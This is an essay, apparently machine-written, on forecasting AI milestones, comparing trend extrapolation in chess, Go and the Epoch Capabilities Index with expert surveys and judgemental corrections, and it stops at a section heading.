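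Suppose a forecaster at the end of 1993 wanted to know when the best program on the list would be rated above every human. The top ratings at the end of each year from 1984 were 1631, 1827, 1827, 1923, 1993, 2027, 2138, 2127, 2174 and 2235. (The small fall in 1991 is possible because the association re-estimated ratings as programs played more games.) With t counted from the end of 1984, the best-fitting line has a = 1716 and b = 60.9. Garry Kasparov's highest rating was 2851, so the line crosses it at

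t = (2851 − 1716) / 60.9 = 18.6 years

which is August 2003. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), it happened in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902. The forecast was three years early, at a distance of about ten years. The forecaster has a small advantage here, because Kasparov had not yet reached 2851 in 1993. With the record of the time, a little over 2800, the line would cross about a year sooner.

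The same calculation in other years gives these results:

| Line drawn at the end of | Points per year | Crossing date | Compared with 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 82 | 1999 | 7 years early |
| 1990 | 75 | 2000 | 6 years early |
| 1993 | 61 | 2003 | 3 years early |
| 1998 | 53 | 2006 | right |
| 2003 | 56 | 2005 | 1 year early |

The early trend lines were too steep mainly because the top rating jumped by 196 points in 1985, and there were few other years of data to reduce the effect of that jump. By 1998 the slope had settled close to the 50 points a year that Grace reports for chess programs over four decades.

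The association also lowered its ratings by about 70 points in 1989 and by another 100 in 2000, according to the Chessprogramming wiki. It made the second cut because the top programs looked too strong compared with humans. Without that cut, the best program would have passed 2851 in 2002 instead of 2006. The 1993 line's prediction would then have been about a year late, and the 1998 line's, which looks perfect in the table, more than three years late. The later scale is probably better for this milestone, since the association based it on games against humans. But nobody drawing a line in 1993 could have allowed for the 100-point cut, which changed the date of the milestone by more than the forecast's error.

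### How wrong the date is likely to be

A crossing date needs a margin of error, and Farmer and Lafond derive one from a simple model, the random walk with drift. On the chosen scale, each year's change is a constant drift plus a random shock with standard deviation K. The shocks are permanent, so after a bad year progress continues from the lower level and does not catch up with the old line. The forecaster averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the drift, then projects it forward from the latest value.

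A forecast for τ years ahead can go wrong in two ways. Each of the τ years brings a new shock, and the variances of the shocks add up to K²τ. The estimate of the drift is also off, because it averages only m noisy changes, which gives it a variance of K²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ². Adding the two parts gives

error variance = K² × (τ + τ²/m)

Collecting more data can reduce only the second part, which becomes the larger one when the forecaster looks further ahead than the data go back.

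This error is in points. To turn it into years, divide its standard deviation by the slope:

error in years ≈ (K / b) × √(τ + τ²/m)

In the chess data up to 1993, the nine yearly changes average 67 points, with a standard deviation of 63. At 67 points a year, going from 2235 to 2851 takes 9.2 years, so this method gives early 2003, a few months earlier than the fitted line does. The bracket in the formula comes to 9.2 + 9.2²/9 = 18.6, and its square root is 4.3. The forecast's standard deviation is then 63 × 4.3 = 271 points, or four years. The 1993 forecast was therefore 2003, give or take four years, a range that includes 2006.

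With the same slope and noise, the error grows with distance as follows:

| Years ahead | Error in years, from 9 yearly changes | Error in years, from 36 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| 20 | 7.5 | 5.2 |

Quadrupling the amount of data barely improves a forecast for next year, but it reduces the error in a forecast 20 years ahead by more than two years.

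These margins are a little too narrow. The forecaster also has to estimate K from the same few changes, which multiplies the variance by (m − 1)/(m − 3). For the chess forecast, that raises the error from four years to 4.7. In most technologies, one year of fast progress also tends to follow another. Farmer and Lafond found that ignoring this made the predicted squared errors too small by a factor of about two, so correcting for it would widen the margin by about 40%. In the chess ratings, by contrast, big gains were mostly followed by small ones.

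The margin of error is also wider on the late side. The estimated drift is 67 points a year, with a standard error of 21. If the true drift was 88, programs would pass Kasparov after seven years, about two years ahead of the forecast. If it was 46, they would need more than 13 years, and the forecast would be off by four. Overestimating the drift throws the date off by more than underestimating it by the same amount, so a forecaster should leave more room for a late date than an early one.

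### Does the formula work on real technologies?

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made forecasts from past data on the cost of 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to beer and polyester fibre. They used only six years of costs for each forecast, and covered every possible starting year and every distance up to 20 years, which gave 6,391 forecasts. With the allowance for runs of good and bad years, the errors grew with distance almost exactly as the formula predicts. Up to 11 years ahead, the forecasts had no significant bias towards optimism or pessimism. Beyond that, costs fell slightly more slowly than forecast. Forecasts also improved with longer histories, up to the 16 yearly changes that they tested in detail, so the old data were still useful.

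Trends sometimes broke in these series, and the forecast errors reflect those breaks. The breaks were not large or common enough to make forecasting pointless, which is probably the best reply to the complaint that no trend lasts forever.

But the test was easier for trend extrapolation than real forecasting is. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped the 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole period, including nuclear power, whose cost rose. A forecaster in the middle of the period couldn't have known which technologies would keep improving, and might have extrapolated a fall that later stopped. The data are also all costs or prices. AI scores may have different noise, and companies can train their models for a particular test, which has no clear equivalent in prices.

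They also found that technologies that improved faster were noisier. Their fitted line puts the noise, K, at about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, both measured in natural logarithms. The error in years depends on K divided by the rate of improvement, which is about 1.16 for a technology improving at 0.05 a year and 0.80 for one improving ten times as fast. The error therefore shrinks by less than a third. Faster progress makes milestones easier to date, but much less so than if the noise had stayed the same.

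The formula can also give a probability instead of a single date. The price of solar modules had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with a K of 0.15. Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes to forecast that the fall would continue at about that rate, and gave a 5% chance that modules would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Deep Blue and the choice of series

The SSDF line was a poor guide to the more famous chess milestone. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in a six-game match in May 1997, six years before the 1993 line's crossing date. The association tested programs on ordinary computers, whereas Deep Blue used 480 purpose-built chips. Forecasting the first win over a champion requires a series that includes the most powerful machines anyone is likely to build. Winning a match is also easier than being the stronger player, as AI Impacts notes.

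In 1986 David Levy, who later ran the 1989 survey of chess experts, extrapolated the trend in chess programs' ratings from 1967 to 1985. His line reached world-champion level in 1994, three years before Deep Blue's win. *Computer will defeat W.C. in Year X?* (Phelps and Whitley, 1993), an online discussion of the book in which Levy published both forecasts, gives his own answer to the 1989 survey as 2014. His extrapolation was therefore more accurate than his judgement, which was 17 years out.

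The group's median answer, about 2000, was closer than Levy's. Some experts matched or beat the trend. Feng-hsiung Hsu answered 1994 and Larry Kaufmann 1995. Robert Hyatt, the programmer of the former world computer champion Cray Blitz, answered 2000, but by 1993 he had moved to 2010–2020. He had spent a couple of years on the isolated passed pawn, which has no enemy pawn to stop it and no friendly pawn to defend it. Such a pawn sometimes wins the game and sometimes gets captured, and Hyatt could usually tell which would happen, but his program couldn't. He was right that programs lacked this knowledge, but Deep Blue won in 1997. People who trust trends expect this kind of mistake, because specialists see the obstacles in detail but can't foresee the ways around them.

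Hsu's forecast came from a line as well, though not one drawn against time. Pascutto reports that in 1989 Hsu plotted the strength of existing chess computers against their speed and worked out what it would take to beat the world champion. Hsu, Anantharaman and colleagues (1990), in *A Grandmaster Chess Machine*, explain the reasoning. Programs had gained about 200 rating points for each extra ply, meaning one more move by either player, that they searched. With good pruning, each extra ply meant checking six times as many positions. Their machine, Deep Thought, examined 750,000 positions a second and played at about 2600. The next one would examine a billion, or 1,333 times as many:

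log(1,333) / log(6) = 4.0 extra plies  
2600 + 4.0 × 200 = 3400

That would be 500 points above Kasparov's best rating, and they thought the machine might beat him "perhaps as soon as 1992". Kasparov replied that such a machine might defeat ordinary grandmasters, "But not Karpov and me!"

The machine that won in 1997 examined about 200 million positions a second, a fifth of the planned speed. By the same calculation, it should have played at about 3220, some 320 points above Kasparov, and scored about five points out of six, but it scored three and a half. Six games are too few to measure a rating, but there was earlier evidence that the trend flattened at higher ratings. In a 1970s experiment that Grace describes, Ken Thompson had versions of the program Belle play each other at different search depths. Each extra ply added about 200 points between ratings of 1400 and 2000, and less above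 that.

A later slide in Hsu's *Designing a Single Chip Chess Grandmaster While Knowing Nothing About Chess* plots ratings against search depth, from Belle at four plies to a "target zone" for Deep Blue above Kasparov's level. In the next slides, Hsu adds that speed might not be enough, because grandmasters learn a computer's weaknesses during a match. That had happened to Deep Blue in 1996, when it was level with Kasparov after four games and lost the last two. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's Deep Blue Chess Grandmaster Chips*, explains that the team then made chess knowledge its first design priority and speed its second.

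Hsu's plot correctly indicated that a large gain in speed would bring a program to the champion's level, but the predicted date was five years early. Plotting ratings against speed gives a date only if someone also estimates when the faster machine will exist, and the first finished chips did not arrive until 1995. Levy needed no such estimate because he plotted ratings against time, and past delays in building chess machines had already slowed the rise in ratings that he extrapolated.

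### Joining short tests into one long scale

For decades chess had one scale with no upper limit, but most AI tests have a maximum score. *Interpreting ECI*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI, says these tests saturate in one to three years. By then nearly all the good models score close to the maximum, and the test no longer separates them. This is a serious problem for trend forecasters because the correction for estimating K from the data works only with more than three changes, and a yearly record on a test that saturates after three years never has more than three.

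The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many short tests into one long scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind it. They give each model a capability C, and each test a difficulty D and a slope α. The expected score is an S-shaped function of the gap between the first two:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is high when a test's questions are about equally hard, because a small gain in capability then raises the score a lot. In log-odds, the equation becomes a straight line, α(C − D).

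Models that took more than one test link the tests on a common scale. Suppose two tests each have a slope of 1, and one model scores 88% on the old test and 27% on the new one. Those scores are 2 and −1 in log-odds, so the new test is three units harder. A later model takes only the new test and scores 73%, or 1 in log-odds, so it is two units more capable than the first model. On the old test it would score about 98%, which is too close to the maximum to show how much better it is.

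Ho and colleagues fitted all these numbers at once to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, leaving out models with scores on three tests or fewer. The equation depends only on differences between C and D, so they had to choose a zero point and a unit. They set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, at 0 and its slope at 1. On this scale GPT-4 came out at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. Epoch AI has since moved to a Bayesian version of the method, which gives an uncertainty range for each estimate, and publishes the index on a different scale.

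The best models' capability rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Ho and colleagues did not include dates or computing power in the equation they used to measure capability, so they had not built the straight line into the scale. The result therefore supports extrapolation better than a straight line on a scale chosen to produce one.

A forecaster can also convert the index back into scores, as Epoch AI does with a curve for each test, and so put a date on a milestone that no model is close to. Take an imaginary test with a difficulty of 3 and a slope of 2. A score of 90% is 2.2 in log-odds, so a model needs a capability of 3 + 2.2/2 = 4.1. Starting from GPT-5's 2.65, a rise of 0.55 units a year gets there in

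(4.1 − 2.65) / 0.55 = 2.6 years

The two ends of the confidence interval give times of 2.2 and 3.2 years. This range is too narrow because it accounts only for error in the slope, not for future shocks.

Ho and colleagues also tested the method on past data. They fitted a line to the data up to September 2024, and its predictions for the following year were slightly too low. They chose that cutoff because it was about the worst possible one, just before companies released reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A small error under those conditions is encouraging, but this was only one test, covering one year.

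The index has weaknesses that chess ratings don't have. It assumes that one number can describe a model, but Claude models scored higher than expected on a coding test and lower than expected on a test that uses images. The newest tests probably look harder than they are, because few models have done well enough on them to measure their difficulty accurately. If so, a milestone on such a test would arrive before its crossing date. The result also depends on which tests the index includes, and Ho and colleagues think their set leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

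### Formulas against judgement in other fields

The oldest evidence for formulas comes from psychology. In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what would happen to a patient, student or prisoner. The clinical method relies on someone thinking over the facts of the case, perhaps with colleagues, while the mechanical method combines the facts with an equation. Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies of both methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found that the equation was almost always as good or better. Rufus Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* puts the share of those studies in which the clinician did better at 5% at most.

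The advantage of mechanical prediction over expert judgement is modest. In *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a 2000 meta-analysis of studies on human health and behaviour, Grove, Zald and colleagues found that mechanical predictions were about 10% more accurate on average. They were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on how the comparison was made. In about half of the studies, the choice of method made little difference.

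These results carry over to AI only in part. Researchers can fit a formula for predicting whether prisoners will reoffend to data on thousands of earlier prisoners, but a forecaster of AI milestones has a single, often short, data series, and the milestone happens once. The more relevant lesson is that people combine many pieces of information inconsistently, which is as likely to be true of AI experts as of clinicians.

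In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed that a formula can beat human judgement even without learned weights. In one example, people predicted the first-year grades of graduate students at the University of Illinois from ten facts about each student. On average, their predictions had a correlation of 0.33 with the real grades. Putting the ten facts on a common scale and adding them up gave a correlation of 0.60. This example fits AI better because it shows that a crude rule can beat judgement when there are too few cases to fit a good one. But someone still had to know which ten facts to use and whether each was a good or a bad sign. Extrapolating an AI trend likewise requires someone to choose a series and a scale, and the chess example shows how many years off a forecast can be when the series is badly chosen.

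Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) is closer to milestone forecasting, since it concerns events in the world rather than facts about individuals. Over about two decades, Tetlock collected more than 80,000 probability estimates from 284 experts on politics and economics. Many questions asked whether something, such as a country's growth rate, would stay about the same, go up or go down. Simple rules, including one that assumed the recent rate of change would continue, did better than the experts. This was partly because the experts predicted too much change when most things stayed as they were. That reason does not apply to AI records, which rise so often that predicting no change is usually a poor forecast.

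The closest parallel is with the cost of energy technologies. Meng and colleagues (2021) took experts' forecasts for six of them, made their own forecasts with simple models from the data available at the time, and compared both with costs in 2019. Some of the models extended the trend in costs over time, as Farmer and Lafond did. Others used experience curves, in which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. The models did better, as *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* also reports. Their forecasts were closer to the actual costs, and their ranges contained those costs more often. But nearly all the forecasts, from both models and experts, were too pessimistic, because government policy and growing markets pushed costs down faster than before.

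An experience curve needs years of production data, which a new technology doesn't have. The geothermal article describes how Sievert and colleagues (2024) got around this. They asked experts for two facts that no data series contained, how complex a technology's design was and how much each installation had to be customised, and then looked up how fast costs had fallen for earlier technologies of that kind. This avoided asking experts for future costs, which they estimate badly. When the method was checked on onshore wind and two kinds of solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with the real costs.

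## The case for expert judgement, alone or as a correction to the trend

A trend line reflects only the causes that have already affected the scores, and people in the field often know of others. They may know that a company has ordered ten times as many chips as before, that a new training method works in small experiments, or that a large team has just taken up the problem. They may also know that a tenth of a test's answer key is wrong, so scores will probably stall near 90%. Michael Bowling drew on early results from neural networks when he predicted that computers would master Go within five years.

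Experts can also give a date for a task even if nobody has tracked progress on it. In 2016 AI researchers estimated when a machine would fold laundry as well as a person, write a decent history essay for a high school class, or compose a Top 40 song. No yearly record existed for any of these. A trend forecaster would have had to decline the question or find a related series, and choosing a close enough series takes expert judgement.

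In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), the psychologists Kahneman and Klein list what must be in place before a formula can replace a person: the right variables, a measurable outcome, a body of similar cases, a benefit that justifies the effort, and little risk that changing conditions will make the formula obsolete. A benchmark supplies the measurable outcome, but similar cases are scarce, and conditions change whenever researchers find a new way to train models.

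### When intuition deserves trust

Kahneman spent much of his career showing how intuition goes wrong, while Klein studied fire commanders whose intuition was excellent. They expected to disagree, but they agreed on two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment has to be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the expert must have been able to learn them through long practice with quick, clear feedback. Some nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit met both conditions. They could tell that an infant was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Stock pickers fail the first condition, because the price already reflects any public information that would help them.

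Kahneman and Klein take their definition of skilled intuition from Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, who called it "nothing more and nothing less than recognition". Simon had little experience to draw on in 1957, when he predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Chess programs had only just begun to play complete games, and nobody had seen one improve from beginner to champion. Deep Blue's win came 30 years after his deadline. Robert Hyatt had far more experience of chess programs, but his 1993 forecast of 2010 or later was too late.

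AI milestones partly meet the first condition, because AI records rise more steadily than political events unfold. Kahneman and Klein think long-range political forecasting is impossible, and Tetlock's experts did no better at it than untrained newspaper readers. But a steady AI record helps trend extrapolation at least as much as it helps an expert. To forecast better than the trend, an expert needs other cues that are just as reliable, such as results from small training runs.

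The second condition is the bigger problem. A researcher who changes a training method may find out within days whether it worked, so she can become very good at predicting which changes will work. But if she predicts that AI will reach some milestone in 20 years, she may get feedback only once in her career. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning that a person is skilled at some tasks in a field and unskilled at others that seem closely related. Experts have trouble noticing this in themselves because they can feel equally certain about both kinds of task.

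So experts should do best on questions about the next few months in their own area, and worst on dates decades away. There is some evidence for the first claim. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median forecast, made about a year ahead, was mostly accurate on benchmarks related to AI research.

In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 published predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. They first compared AI prediction with a list of task features that help or hinder experts, such as whether the task repeats, whether people can break it into parts, and whether they get feedback. The only feature that clearly favoured AI forecasters was that everyone expects some errors. Armstrong then reduced each prediction to a single year and sorted the predictions by whether the author had relevant expertise.

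Experts and non-experts made similar predictions. Human-level AI was 16 to 25 years away in 21 of the 62 expert predictions (34%) and 13 of the 33 non-expert predictions (39%). The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 had a similar spread. Experts also disagreed with one another, often by 50 years. Armstrong and Sotala also tested the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own death, and found no support for it. Only 12 of the 55 predictions they could check fell within five years of the end of the predictor's expected lifespan.

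The similar spread of dates from experts and non-experts is good evidence that the experts were not using much special knowledge, but they may still have been more accurate. Two groups can give the same spread of dates even if one does better at each point in time, and the non-experts may have repeated what experts told them. The predictions also came from people who chose to publish a date, and they may not be typical of the field.

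Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between milestones that need "grind", meaning lots of money and hard work, and those that need a new insight. People forecast grind fairly well. Video games, for example, often come out late but seldom absurdly late. Insights are much harder to date, and mathematicians rarely even try to predict when someone will solve a problem like the Riemann hypothesis. An expert who believes that only grind remains has to argue for that belief before giving a date.

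### The 2016 survey and its 32 milestones

Surveys avoid the problem of relying on people who choose to publish forecasts. In 2016 Katja Grace, who had earlier measured progress in Go and chess programs, wrote to researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. About 21% of them, 352 people, replied. She asked for forecasts of human-level AI and 32 narrower milestones, most of which were specific enough to check later.

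The survey counted a milestone as feasible once one of the best-resourced labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. Some respondents gave the number of years until the chance of a milestone being feasible reached 10%, 50% and 90%, while others gave the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the surveys, each person saw only a random selection of the questions so that the survey could cover more topics. The invitations didn't mention AI risk, to avoid attracting mainly people who worry about it.

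Scott Alexander, in *Through a Glass Darkly*, graded the 32 milestones in 2023 and called the experts' overall performance "just right". Their median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for six others. They put the history essay in 2023, the year Alexander judged that AI could write one. The only milestone that fell outside their range was beating the best humans at the video game Angry Birds. They had been 90% sure that AI would do this by then, but it hadn't, probably because no leading lab had seriously tried.

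Scoring the same answers as probabilities gives a similar but less flattering result. By February 2023, ten of the milestones had happened on a fairly strict reading, and the experts' probabilities implied about nine. Their Brier score was 0.21. Some simple rivals help to show how good that is:

| Forecast for each of the 32 milestones | Brier score |
|---|---|
| 0% for all of them (the no-change forecast) | 0.31 |
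| The experts' probabilities, dealt out at random | 0.27 on average |
| 31% for all of them | 0.21 |
| The experts' probabilities | 0.21 |

The experts beat the random deal, so they knew something about which milestones would come first. But they did no better than someone who gave all 32 milestones the same 31% chance, which turned out to be the right figure. Nobody could have known that figure in 2016, so the experts deserve credit for getting the total about right, though distinguishing between milestones added little to their accuracy.

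Both gradings depend on debatable judgements about whether a milestone was met. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues counted the Atari milestone as met in March 2020, when a DeepMind program beat the standard human scores. Alexander's table still lists it as unmet three years later. Zhang and colleagues counted only two of the 2016 milestones as met by the start of 2022, while the experts' answers implied about four. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance.

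Early scoring also favoured the experts because it left out their most distant dates. They expected AI to prove new theorems good enough for top mathematics journals in 2066, a date nobody could check in 2023. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reports that AI solved a Millennium Prize Problem in September 2026 and had solved hundreds of other open problems by October. The survey also required the AI to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict judge might wait a little longer to count the milestone as met, but the experts' date will still be wrong by decades.

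### Why the 2022 survey did so much worse

Grace repeated the survey in the summer of 2022 with the same questions, and this time the experts' predictions were very inaccurate. By Alexander's grading, nine milestones had happened earlier than the experts predicted, and none had happened on time or late. The experts had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of happening that early.

AI had already reached some of the milestones before the survey. Pluribus had beaten top poker players in 2019, but the median forecast for AI playing well enough to win the World Series of Poker was 2027. Respondents might have assumed that a question about something already achieved must mean something harder. That can't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed, which they had expected to take between four and ten years. The correlation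 between the order in which they expected AI to reach the milestones and the actual order was only 0.1 to 0.2.

Alexander suspects that many respondents picked a number of years that sounded reasonable for a problem of that difficulty instead of working out a date. If everyone had done this, the forecast dates would have moved six years later between 2016 and 2022, whereas firm dates would not have moved without new information. The forecast date for the median milestone moved three years later, exactly halfway between these two outcomes.

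The answers support this. In 2016, 15 of the 32 median dates were exactly ten years away, and the six milestones reached before their median dates were all among those 15. In 2022, half of the 32 were exactly five years away. The experts had noticed that AI was speeding up and had switched to a smaller round number. Ten years was a decent general guess in 2016, but five years was much too long in 2022 for tasks that language models were about to master.

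This weakens the 2016 result a good deal, because a group that seems to have got the total right by choosing a lucky round number has not shown it can do so again.

### How the dates for human-level AI have moved

The milestone that gets the most attention is human-level AI, which the 2016 survey described as machines doing every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The surveys since 2012 give these dates for an even chance of it, or of something close to it:

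| Survey | Date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 2040–2050 | about 30 |
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2019 | 2060 | 41 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 38 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| 2026 | 2050 | 24 |

The date hardly changed from 2016 to 2022, although individual opinions did. In 2019 Zhang and colleagues resurveyed people who had answered in 2016 and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. As a group, these 49 had moved from 2062 to 2076, a change small enough to be chance in a sample of that size. The 2019 respondents gave earlier dates than the 2016 group for 13 of 18 narrower milestones, though not for the overall goal. Their date for a New York Times bestseller was almost 25 years earlier.

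Then the date moved 13 years earlier between the summer of 2022 and October 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT. The 2023 survey was also much larger, with 2,778 respondents from six publication venues instead of about 700 from two. The shift may partly reflect a different mix of respondents, but a change that large in 14 months was probably due more to events than to the sample.

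The 2026 figure is the expert median from the Forecasting Research Institute. Its survey used a different panel and a different definition, and it assumed that AGI arrives before 2100. The small move from 2047 to 2050 is therefore not evidence that AI researchers have become more pessimistic. The experts' uncertainty is more informative. The median expert gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, a gap of 26 years.

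The newest survey of AI researchers dates from December 2024. Todd reports that more than 1,000 took part, and that their median date for AI solving an unsolved mathematics problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. AI did this 21 months after the survey. This is the clearest failure of expert judgement in the surveys, because the respondents build AI systems and answered after reasoning models had appeared. Pooling their answers didn't help, since most of them gave dates that were too late.

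Some experts forecast much better than the median expert. In a 2025 survey described in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a quarter of the experts put the chance of AI solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040 at 81% or more, while another quarter put it at 30% or less. A policymaker in 2025 had no good way to tell which quarter to believe.

Armstrong and Sotala's finding that experts and laypeople give the same dates may also no longer hold. Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, found that 91% of staff at the AI company Anthropic expect AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. Anthropic's staff see results before outsiders do, and the case for experts relies on that advantage. But they also have a stake in the answer and may have joined the company because they already expected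 fast progress, so the outcome in 2030 will be better evidence of their insight than the size of the gap.

### The same question in two wordings

The dates in the table depend heavily on how the question was worded. In 2016 Grace also asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. That is close to the first question, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but the median date was 2138, 77 years later than the first question's 2061. It rose to 2164 in 2022 and fell to 2116 in 2023. AI Impacts described the 2023 changes in both questions' dates as a drop of one to five decades, which is correct but doesn't help much in deciding which date to believe.

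A smaller change in wording also affects forecasts. In 2016, researchers who were asked when AI would have a 50% chance of being able to do a certain image-recognition task answered 2020. Those who were asked for the chance that it could do so by 2026 answered 50%, which puts the same milestone six years later. In 2019, people who were asked for years gave shorter times to human-level AI than those who were asked for probabilities. Zhang and colleagues put the difference at 57%, but their coefficient of −0.57 is on a logarithmic scale, so the times were about 43% shorter.

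People with a settled view would give matching answers to both versions. Many respondents had probably never considered the question in these terms, so the wording influenced their answers. AI Impacts keeps all the versions in each survey so that readers can see how much the answers differ, and recommends treating them as rough estimates. A forecaster who uses a survey date should at least look up the answer to the other wording. A 13-year change between surveys is weak evidence when the two wordings produce answers 77 years apart.

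### Starting from the trend and correcting it

Many forecasters take a middle position. They start from the date when the trend reaches the milestone and move it only when they know something that the data don't yet reflect. Paul Meehl, whose 1954 book made the case for formulas, allowed for this. In his example, a formula correctly predicts that a man goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who learns that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. The danger is that people who are allowed to overrule a formula will see exceptions like this too often.

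The best evidence on this comes from business. *Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies where staff adjusted software's predictions of product demand by hand. In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help most, while small ones often reduced accuracy. Lowering a forecast was much more likely to help than raising it, and upward adjustments were more often in the wrong direction.

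Large changes probably did better because people seldom make one without a specific reason, such as a coming sales promotion, but may make small ones out of habit. That lesson should carry over to AI, but the finding about direction probably doesn't, because it reflects optimism about sales, and recent forecasts of AI have mostly been too low. Staff in these companies also learn within weeks or months how their forecasts turned out, so they meet Kahneman and Klein's second condition far better than anyone forecasting what AI will be like in 2040.

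Todd gives an example of a correction that made forecasts less accurate. In early 2025 AI scores had been rising faster for about a year, and he couldn't tell whether this would last, so he set many of his forecasts about halfway between the old pace and the new one. The faster pace continued, and those forecasts were too low. He had no particular reason to expect a slowdown, only a general feeling that fast progress tends to return to normal. The business evidence is a reason to avoid this kind of adjustment.

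Turning the expert's knowledge into a rule also helps. In a study that Kahneman and Klein describe, Lewis Goldberg had 29 clinicians diagnose patients from personality tests and built a formula that imitated each clinician. On new patients, the formulas were almost always more accurate than the clinicians they imitated, because they applied the same weights every time. An AI expert could state how much a doubling of computing power adds to a score, then use a formula to do the arithmetic.

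Go provides the numbers for an example. At the end of 2014 the best programs were at about 5.5 on the scale of amateur ranks, and since 2009 they had gained 0.89 ranks a year. To reach the 9 of a top professional, they needed

(9 − 5.5) / 0.89 = 3.9 years

which points to late 2018. (The earlier table gives 2017 for the same slope because it starts from the fitted line, which was above the programs' real level by then.)

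Now suppose that someone inside a large company knows that its program will run on 32 times as much hardware within a year. That is five doublings. Hardware normally doubles every two years or so, and the past gains already include this, so half a doubling has to come off. At half a stone per doubling, the rule that Hearn used, the other 4.5 doublings are worth 2.25 ranks. The corrected time is

(9 − 5.5 − 2.25) / 0.89 = 1.4 years

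or about May 2016. AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol that March.

The close match is partly luck, because the calculation leaves out AlphaGo's neural networks and the shrinking returns to hardware. Assuming a gain of a quarter of a stone per doubling, the predicted date moves to autumn 2017. Both corrected dates are still closer to the actual date than the uncorrected one. But an outsider could not have made the correction, because it depends on knowing the company's plans.

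More hardware raises the level once, after which progress continues at the old rate, but other changes increase the rate itself. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is now progressing at about twice its historical rate, and its guess that AI's own contribution to the research accounts for perhaps 80% of the speed-up. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. A milestone two years away at the old rate would be 12 months away at the new one, with a range of 8 to 18 months. A forecaster has to apply this multiplier to the historical slope, because the latest scores may already reflect part of the speed-up, and doubling a slope fitted to them would count that part twice.

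When an expert disagrees with the trend but cannot name a cause, the simplest response is to average the two forecast dates. In a 1990 study of sales forecasts, Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch found that giving equal weight to a statistical model and a manager did better than relying on either alone. If both forecasts typically miss by three years and their errors are unrelated, the average typically misses by 2.1 years. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, it misses by 2.6 years, and if both forecasts always make the same error, it still misses by three.

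Averaging the trend with expert judgement helped in chess but not in Go. David Levy's trend line put a computer's win over the world chess champion in 1994, and the median forecast in his 1989 survey of experts was about 2000. The average is 1997, the right year, because one forecast was too early and the other too late. For Go, averaging Yamashita's trend forecast of 2015 with Coulom's expert forecast of 2024 gives about 2020, which is worse than the trend alone. Averaging protects a forecaster from choosing the worse of the two forecasts, but it is sometimes less accurate than the better one. It also works less well when the experts have already looked at the trend, as most now have, because their forecasts then tend to share its errors.

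## Trends and forecasters scored on the same questions

A fair comparison of trends and forecasters requires predictions from both on the same questions, made before anyone knows the outcomes. The most direct comparison comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made predictions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics between June and October 2022. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had an answer.

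The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, scored the participants against two algorithms, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters did not beat either algorithm. The median of their forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

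The participants were much more accurate than educated members of the public who answered the same questions. The public's accuracy was at about the 3rd percentile of participants. Superforecasters and experts working in their own field were almost equally accurate. Even so, a rule that takes a few minutes to apply matched the participants' accuracy.

### Why simple rules are hard to beat

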